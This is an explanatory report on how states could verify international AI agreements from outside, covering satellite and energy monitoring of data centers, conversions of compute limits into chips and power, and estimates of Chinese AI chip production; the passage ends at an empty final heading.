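# Monitoring AI chips and data centers by national technical means

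## What national technical means are and what the AI supply chain shows them

National technical means are ways for one state to check another's conduct without its consent and without access to its sites. The phrase comes from nuclear arms control, where it mainly meant reconnaissance satellites. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence, because the most capable AI models depend on physical resources: AI chips (processors specialized for training or running models, such as Nvidia's H100), the factories that make them, and data centers that can draw as much power as a city. A government that doubts another's account of its AI programme can look for these from outside.

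A state would look for different things depending on the rule it wants to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of violation, a training run (the computation that produces a model) that goes beyond what an agreement permits and a data center that does. A run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the largest runs of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ of them. An agreement might set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or chip capacity above which its rules apply. Wasil and colleagues want warnings of a violation to be reliable and to come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

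### The promises of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union put the term into treaty law on 26 May 1972, when they signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement capped the launchers for such missiles. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the interim agreement both commit each side to check the other with the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", within the generally recognized principles of international law. They also bar each side from interfering with the other's means or using deliberate concealment to impede them. Neither text mentions satellites, and the United States did not publicly acknowledge its photographic reconnaissance satellites until 1978.

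The promise about concealment did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. This exception matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because chip factories and data centers have roofs and windowless walls for ordinary commercial reasons. A clause copied from the 1972 text would forbid camouflage over a cooling plant but would not make activity inside the building any more visible.

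The arrangement was workable for the weapons of 1972 because missile silos and submarines in port are large and outdoors, so they can be counted from above. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that under some of their treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) tracked each other's ready-to-use weapons using only satellites and, presumably, some help from spies. Under other treaties they also reported the number, type and location of their weapons to each other, sent inspectors to verify the reports, and followed missile test flights by radar.

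No state has made comparable promises about AI, so a state that hides a data center from another's satellites today breaks no agreement of this kind. Wasil and colleagues point out that remote sensing works without any agreement, but would work better if states promised to exchange data and not to interfere with each other's sensors, as in START, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range weapons.

### A narrow sense and a wider one

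In its narrow sense the term covers what a state's own instruments can pick up: satellite images, intercepted signals, radar tracks, and readings from seismic and air-sampling stations. Wasil and colleagues stretch it. They sort ten verification methods by whose permission each one needs, and count as national technical means every method that works without the approval of the state under suspicion. Five qualify:

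- remote sensing, in visible light, infrared and other wavelengths;
- whistleblowers;
- energy monitoring;
- analysis of customs data;
- financial intelligence.

The other five need somebody's agreement. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two are devices in the chips, which would report a chip's location or its use for an unauthorized purpose. From here on, "national technical means" has the wider sense, because satellites alone would miss most of what happens between the chip factory and the finished model.

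The methods on the wider list are a little less unilateral than its definition suggests, as their precedents show. Satellite imagery has solid precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely uses it to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities, and the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site. Energy data has a decent precedent too. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and inferred that the growth figures were too high. Analysts could similarly use the power that reaches a data center to roughly estimate its computing speed, although Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

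Whistleblowing and financial intelligence are different because their precedents rely on a government's authority over firms at home. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions, and three of them shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and one such report led to the discovery of a bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. A government has no such authority over a laboratory in a rival state. It can reward and protect an insider who gets in touch, and it can require its own banks and exporters to report, but a purchase in local currency from a local chip maker may never appear in their records.

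Customs work can also depend on a foreign government's consent. Under its Blue Lantern program, the US State Department checks buyers of American defence goods before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Checks after delivery often require a visit to the buyer, which an unwilling government can refuse. Some refinements that Wasil and colleagues suggest, such as regular interviews with a laboratory's employees, would in practice need consent too.

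### From lithography tool to training run

All of these methods target one production chain, which starts with lithography tools, machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. The factory that houses these tools, called a fab, takes each wafer through hundreds of steps over several months. A finished wafer holds several dozen large processors, some of them defective.

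Elsewhere, a very small number of firms make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of thin memory chips fast enough to keep the processor supplied with data. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a common base, which completes the AI chip. Other companies build the chips into servers, often eight to a server, and ship them to a data center, whose owner has meanwhile built the halls, cooling plant and grid connection. Once the power is on, engineers network the chips into a cluster, a set of chips that work on one task. Training a large model then takes the cluster weeks or months.

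| Stage | What an outsider can see | What stays indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | Export licences, the supplier's sales figures, heavy freight | Which chips a tool prints and how many hours it runs |
| Fab | New halls, gas and water plants, a substation, orders for equipment and chemicals | Number of wafers, designs in production, share of chips that work |
| High-bandwidth memory | Factory expansions, company accounts, trade in memory | Division of output between this and ordinary memory, stockpiles |
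| Advanced packaging | Buildings, equipment orders, suppliers' reports | Number and type of finished AI chips |
| Server assembly | Imports of components, sales figures, hiring | Which chips are inside a closed case |
| Shipment | Customs entries, freight records, payments | True contents of a crate, final user |
| Data center construction | Cleared land, halls, cooling units, generators, power lines | Number and type of chips that the halls will hold |
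| Power-up | Waste heat, running fans, load on the grid | The computers' exact share of the load, how hard the chips work |
| Training | Continued heat and load, reports from insiders, sometimes a published model | The task, the customer, the total FLOP, the model itself |

The two qualities that Wasil and colleagues ask for trade off against each other along this chain. A new fab is visible years before anyone could train a model on its chips, but it might make phone processors instead. Heat from a finished data center is much better evidence that a large computing site exists, but by then the training run may be weeks away or already under way.

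Each stage feeds the next, which helps somewhat because analysts can compare estimates from different stages. Suppose an agency estimates that a country has packaged 100,000 AI chips but can find data centers for only 60,000. It then knows that 40,000 chips need an explanation, although it has not located an undeclared facility. The chips could be in a warehouse or abroad, or the first estimate could be wrong. Analysts call this comparison chip accounting, and much of the case for monitoring without access depends on how small they can make the error in each estimate.

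The count can most easily go wrong during shipment, because a server is valuable and fits in a crate. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing that he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. He gave no number in the quoted remark, so it is evidence of smuggling but not of its scale.

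A chip's location may also be a poor guide to who uses it. New US controls aim to stop Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third countries over the internet. A satellite image of a data center in such a country would look the same whoever the tenant was, so an agency that wants to know how much computing power a state *uses* has to examine contracts and payments as well as what it sees on that state's soil.

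### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear monitoring is the obvious model for monitoring AI, and in some respects a fair one. Baker notes that in both fields states would have to track nationwide inventories of dual-use goods (those with both restricted and ordinary civil uses), restrain companies as well as governments, and protect secrets while doing so. Two physical differences make AI harder to monitor.

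Computation emits no radiation that identifies it. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation at energies characteristic of each isotope, so a detector close enough to a sample can identify it. A nuclear explosion can be detected from much farther away. Baker describes an international network of 300 stations whose sensors pick up the acoustic waves and airborne particles from a test, which analysts use to work out where it took place. An AI chip turns almost all its electricity into heat, and a watt of heat from a training run is the same as a watt from video streaming or cryptocurrency mining. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of large computing facilities is hard to mask. That heat can help locate a facility, but it does not help much in determining what the computers inside are working on.

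The other difference is that anyone who holds a trained model can copy it. Each nuclear warhead needs its own kilograms of scarce material, and inspectors can weigh what a state has. A model is a file of numbers, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying the file leaves the original intact, and no outside sensor detects it. If an agency discovers a secret training run late, it can demand the data center, but the model may already be somewhere else, whereas inspectors who discover a secret enrichment plant late can still demand the material.

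Because a trained model can be copied like any other file, monitoring is far more useful before and during training than afterward. This is also why proposals concentrate on the hardware. Chips cannot be copied this way, few factories can make them, and a state needs a great many of them to run a stolen or copied model for millions of users or to train the next one.

Baker is cautiously optimistic. He argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. But the system he describes relies on mechanisms built onto the chips and inspectors who check them, so his optimism does not extend to a monitor who has neither. The history he recounts does show why such a monitor is worth having, since the IAEA's older safeguards, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect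 undeclared ones.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement in force appears to rely on national technical means. The most prominent talks, between the United States and China, have so far produced nothing that such means could measure.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, within their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). They made it a standing arrangement after the Trump-Xi summit in Washington later that month. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised another meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American and Chinese statements are otherwise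 nearly identical, and say the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The quoted passages contain no limits on chips or computation and no provision for verification.

An incident channel is a promise to tell the other side when something has gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

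The Shenzhen summit of 19 November brought pledges of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also notes. The rule would be hard to check from outside, since a satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program chose a target.

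The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. By early December, there seems to have been no public account of a result or confirmation that the round took place. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had already called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If he is right, such monitoring will for some time serve rules that one state imposes by itself, such as the American export controls.

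## Converting a compute limit into chips, power and buildings

A satellite can find a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts, but it is nearly useless for finding a few servers in an office. The compute limit determines which of these a monitoring agency has to look for. Proposed bans on single training runs start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and the sites that could be used to break them also differ in size by a factor of a thousand.

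### The formula

The conversion takes one multiplication:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds**

Peak speed is the maximum the manufacturer states, in FLOP per second. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve over a whole run. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

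An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization it delivers about 396 trillion. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), one H100 does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 325 H100s.

The chip draws up to 700 watts. With the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, a reasonable allowance is 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the 325 chips need 0.3 to 0.5 MW. The table repeats the calculation for larger runs, for a run stretched to a year, and for Nvidia's later B200. The B200 has a peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second in the same number format and an assumed draw of 2 kilowatts, including the server, network and cooling.

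| Training run | H100s, 90 days | H100s, one year | B200s, 90 days | B200s, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 (0.3–0.5 MW) | 80 (0.08–0.12 MW) | 143 (0.3 MW) | 35 (0.07 MW) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 (3–5 MW) | 800 (0.8–1.2 MW) | 1,430 (3 MW) | 350 (0.7 MW) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 (33–49 MW) | 8,000 (8–12 MW) | 14,300 (29 MW) | 3,500 (7 MW) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 (325–490 MW) | 80,000 (80–120 MW) | 143,000 (290 MW) | 35,000 (70 MW) |

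A violator gains more from running the computation for longer than from using newer chips. Spreading it over a year instead of 90 days cuts the site to a quarter of its size. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but also draws more power, so switching to it cuts the site's electricity demand by only about 30 percent.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in roughly 2,000 square metres, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore fill three or four containers. If floor space is proportional to the number of chips, a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 650 square metres, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 65,000, or nine football pitches.

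Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, though this threshold rests on a single study. By the same formula, 10 MW of H100s can do 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and about 10²⁶ in a year. Satellite monitoring therefore looks more than adequate for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, poor for 10²⁵, and hopeless for 10²⁴.

How long a set of chips needs to reach a compute limit depends on the number format and on utilization. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for training, as with 16-bit numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, the same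 chips would need five years. An agency outside the building knows neither the format nor the utilization, so its estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2.5 even if it has counted the chips perfectly.

A cautious agency would assume that the violator makes every choice that reduces the number of chips needed. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 14,000 chips and 28 MW if it uses B200s and 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization for a full year. That is still above the 10 MW mark, but far less power than a 490 MW campus uses. On the same assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 14 chips, which fit in two servers.

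The formula also gives the total number of chips, but not how many sites they occupy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several data centers of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and a site with 5,000 H100s draws only 5 to 7.5 MW.

### The limits in the proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the thresholds in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals give numerical thresholds, while the other four deal with verification methods and don't specify a threshold.

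| Proposal | Ban on training runs | Reporting or licensing of runs | Limits on speed | Equivalent at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP | Declaration above 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100s, about 0.02 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | None | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as an example | 100,000 H100s, 100–150 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ | 100 and 10,000 H100s, 0.1–0.15 and 10–15 MW |
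| Aguirre | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra checks from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ | 1,000 and 100,000 H100s, 1–1.5 and 100–150 MW |

Two entries differ from those in Koopmanschap and Barten's table, which lists 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit set by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. In that paper, 10²⁵ is one of the figures that "regulatory proposals often cite", and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may reflect what the group had in mind, but the group's proposal does not include a ban at that level.

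The other difference concerns Anthony Aguirre's numbers, which appear in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human. His 10²⁰ FLOP per second caps how fast anyone may run a trained model, but the table presents it as a general limit on processing speed. His 10¹⁸ does apply to clusters, whose chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing above that level. The figures for Miotti and colleagues are those Koopmanschap and Barten report from *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for policymakers.

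Some laws already set thresholds in this range. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators can handle reports on a few hundred models, but if training above the same threshold were banned, monitors would have to look for a kind of run that many companies had recently treated as routine.

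Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI argues that the limit should leave a wide margin because nobody knows how much computation a dangerously capable system would take. It also expects any such agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time a 10²⁴ FLOP run will produce a better model. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, already exceeds the proposed limit. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

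MIRI says it did not give visibility much priority in that choice, though it grants that 100,000 chips working on a 10²⁶ FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on a 10²⁴ FLOP run (each would take about a month). It also concedes that the 16-chip limit probably cannot be monitored reliably. One commenter objected that an agreement should start from what its members can enforce.

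If the danger begins near 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁷ would be easy to check but would not protect anyone. A limit of 10²⁴ would need the compulsory declarations, inspectors inside data centers and monitored chip facilities that Scher and colleagues propose. National technical means could support that system by looking for large omissions from the declarations, but they could not replace it.

An outside monitor can check limits on speed somewhat more easily than limits on total FLOP. An agency needs only the number and type of chips to show that a cluster exceeds 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, but to show that a run exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, it must also establish how long the chips worked and that they worked on one model. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, included a reporting rule based on speed. The rule covered single data centers with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP per second and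 fast internal networks, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick. That speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which would need a facility that is easy to tell apart from an office building.

A limit on computing speed can also make a prohibited run take too long to be practical. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would need almost eight years to complete 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips for the same reason. A cluster below that limit could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP.

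### Why the required size shrinks

Better chips and better algorithms both help a violator. Faster, more efficient chips shrink the site needed for a fixed number of FLOP. Better algorithms don't change the size of that site, but they improve the model trained there. Five years of algorithmic progress would make a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP no harder to check, but models trained below it would be much more capable.

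Regulators would then have to choose between a limit they can check and one that still covers the danger. In most of the proposals, the limit is expected to fall. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a regular expert panel, which would adjust the threshold whenever a model matches its predecessors' performance with less computation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. The limit could therefore fall tenfold overnight, while the resolution of the agency's satellites would stay the same.

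The usual estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied the initial training of language models. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Scher and colleagues round this to a factor of three per year. MIRI says in its post that more recent data point to a much faster trend, but gives no figure.

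Suppose that today a dangerous model takes a 10 MW site, and that the limit follows the danger down. The time until 1 MW is enough depends heavily on where in Ho's interval the truth lies:

| Computation needed halves every | Reduction per year | 10 MW becomes 1 MW, same chips | The same, if B200s replace H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 1.9 years |
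| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |

Data centers and satellites both take years to plan and build, so on the middle estimate, a monitoring system designed around 10 MW sites could be obsolete soon after it began work. The ceiling of 16 H100s set by Scher and colleagues leaves even less margin. Divided by three each year, it falls below one H100 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, which is why their agreement also restricts research on algorithms, although satellites cannot observe it.

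Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such invention would reduce the power needed for a violation from 10 MW to 1.4 MW, and the monitoring agency might not yet know about the invention.

Capability gained after initial training is even harder to capture in a single number. Developers improve a finished model with further rounds of training, called post-training, and can also let it compute for longer over each answer. Someone who starts from a published model skips the large initial training run. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many openly available. Their proposed agreement would therefore ban post-training older models with more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit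 for training new ones.

A cluster within their ceiling on undeclared chips could still break that lower ban. On their own assumptions, 16 H100s do 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, so the cluster would pass 10²³ in about ten weeks. It would draw 16 to 24 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for an electric car.

Aguirre tries to deal with post-training by counting all the computation behind a model, including the training of the model it started from and of any larger model that supplied its training data. This stops a developer from presenting the last small step as the whole effort. It does little for a monitor without access, who would have to know which model the developer started from and would have only the last small step left to observe.

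## Monitoring chip factories and estimating their output

An agency can estimate how many chips a country makes even if it cannot find 325 chips in an office building. That total, plus imports and existing stock, limits the size of any secret cluster. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach to searching for secret data centers, partly because the AI chip supply chain is narrow.

### The suppliers

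A few firms dominate each of the four main stages of production.

| Stage | Main suppliers worldwide | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | None yet, only a state-run prototype |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, with almost all of the output | SMIC, Hua Hong, plants with ties to Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

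Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could monitor chip production and, in the worst case, halt it. They are referring to the firms in the middle column, all of which are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, where governments can demand their records. An outside monitor of China would have more difficulty with the firms in the right column. Their most important customer is Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips.

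### Lithography machines

ASML's most advanced EUV machines cost around $250 million, weigh 180 tons and are roughly the size of a school bus, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. An agency with the company's sales records could list the buyer of every such machine without satellite imagery.

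That list would miss China's AI chips, because SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes them without EUV. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which slows production and raises its cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, expects SMIC to remain at the 5 to 7 nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. These figures are names for generations of technology, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors. Chinese fabs also buy DUV machines for ordinary chips, so a purchase alone doesn't show that a fab is making AI chips.

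China has now begun to make its own DUV machines. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai with no website. A source provided the name, and corporate records then showed the company's two shareholders and its capital of 7 billion yuan. It shares an address with a lithography start-up called Yuliangsheng. Aishengna reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

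Foreign export registers will not list chipmaking machines built in China, but the machines' parts may still be traceable. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the flagship machine Huawei is funding uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Investigators could ask both companies how the lenses ended up in that machine.

### The fab from outside

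A leading-edge fab is hard to hide because of everything its cleanroom needs. A large one typically draws 100 megawatts or more, uses thousands of cubic metres of water a day and employs a thousand or more people. It also has gas tanks, chemical stores and a wastewater treatment plant. It takes years to build, and satellites pass over the site throughout that time.

A fab's power and water use is a better guide to its size than to its output. Fans, pumps and chillers run day and night to keep the air clean, however many wafers are inside, so when production drops, the electricity load drops much less. An agency that knows the load can roughly estimate the maximum number of wafers the fab could produce, but it can't tell whether the fab is producing that many.

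The load also does not depend much on which chips the fab is making. The same machines can make phone processors and AI chips on the same day. Only the masks change, which are quartz plates about 15 centimetres across.

Company accounts help a little in estimating output. SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) and close to full capacity in the third (Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). With so little idle capacity, SMIC could make many more AI chips only by opening new lines or turning other customers away. But the figure is an average over all its fabs, most of which make older kinds of chip, and it comes from SMIC itself.

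A fab's products are the best evidence of what it makes. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how a teardown of a Huawei phone processor revealed SMIC's newest process, N+3. Teardowns can also correct production estimates. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, that found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. An analyst who had credited every 910C to SMIC would have overestimated what SMIC could make. But analysts need to obtain a chip to take it apart, and a state might never sell the chips it makes for a secret cluster.

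### Two projects in Shenzhen

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three chip plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* says the newspaper's Planet Labs satellite images, taken in 2022 and April 2025, show a huge complex under construction since 2022. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* says the factories share a distinctive style.

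The images showed where the plants were and how fast they grew. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter and on visits to the area to connect the plants to Huawei. Ownership records alone would have been misleading, because two of the three plants reportedly belong to other firms, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. One is SiCarrier, a toolmaker that began in a Huawei laboratory, according to TrendForce. The other is SwaySure, which makes memory chips.

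Elsewhere in Shenzhen, a team that included former ASML engineers completed a working prototype of an EUV machine in early 2025. The public learned of it only that December, when Reuters reported it, citing people with knowledge of the project but no satellite images. The prototype is many times larger than ASML's machines and fills nearly a whole factory floor, but from above the building looked like the city's many other factories.

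To keep the programme secret, the organisers gave recruits identity cards in false names, and nobody outside the compound was to know they were there. But a programme with thousands of engineers still left traces. Government documents listed signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan for foreign-based chip experts. A team under ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and online auctions in China listed old ASML equipment. These traces suggested a large research effort, but none of them proved that a machine was running. Some intelligence services may have known about the machine long before Reuters did.

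The prototype had not produced a working chip by October 2026, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The government's target is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. A separate Chinese start-up claims an EUV light source of 15 watts, but a commercial machine needs roughly 500. An outside monitor that misses the invention of a critical machine may therefore still have several years to notice the factories that would use it.

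### Memory and packaging

To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer starts with the same kind of wafers used for ordinary memory, then drills vertical connections through the chips and stacks them. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had a capacity of a little over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI, using later SemiAnalysis figures, puts the share of CXMT's capacity used for high-bandwidth memory at about 9 percent in 2026. That share could exceed 30 percent by 2030, but CXMT's buildings would look the same.

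Purchases of drilling and stacking tools are a better sign, but they can come years before the tools are used. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected sanctions. China also stockpiled foreign memory before controls took full effect. The United States announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Including other deliveries, China had about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Trade records can show that such a stockpile entered the country, but an agency has to infer how much is left from the number of finished chips.

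Packaging plants do not need lithography as fine as a fab's, and China has had many of them for decades. A monitor can look at the makers of bonding machines, which join pieces of silicon together. Besi, a leading supplier, publishes its revenue from China every quarter, and Epoch AI found that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. That rise may be better evidence about chip production in 2030 than in 2026, because Huawei does not plan to stack processors in its Ascend chips until 2030. EV Group, whose machines matter more for that plan, is private and publishes no accounts.

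### An output estimate for Huawei

An agency can estimate a year's production from a few inputs:

**chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield**

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. Huawei's 2026 flagship chip, the Ascend 950, joins two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 of these dies, after losses around the edge.

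SMIC does not publish its yield, so the agency has to model it. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any falls exponentially as the dies get larger:

**die yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)**

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. It assumes that 70 percent of these processors work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, 35 percent of the Ascend 950's dies would work, leaving 50 good dies per wafer, or 25 pairs. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent for earlier Ascend chips. If the same yield applies to the Ascend 950, each wafer produces about 20 finished chips.

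The older Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A wafer holds 80 of these dies, but only 18 percent would work, and the wafer would yield fewer than six finished chips. Huawei probably shrank the dies because of this low output.

On these assumptions, SMIC could make 4.8 million Ascend 950s a year from 20,000 wafers a month if it made nothing else. Limited memory supply keeps the real number far lower. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026. The last column of the table below adds the number of wafers those chips would need at the yields calculated above.

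| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory with lower bandwidth | 750,000 | 3,100 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 6,300 |
| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 1,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 300 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 10,700 |

SMIC would have needed somewhat fewer wafers than this, since Huawei also had a stock of dies from TSMC. Packaging could lower the number of chips further. Epoch AI assumes packaging does not, and says its figures for chips with Chinese memory are upper bounds if packaging or processors run short first.

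Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of its estimate for Nvidia. Still, if the true total were 10 percent higher, the uncounted 88,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days, at the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier for the H100.

### Why the published estimates differ

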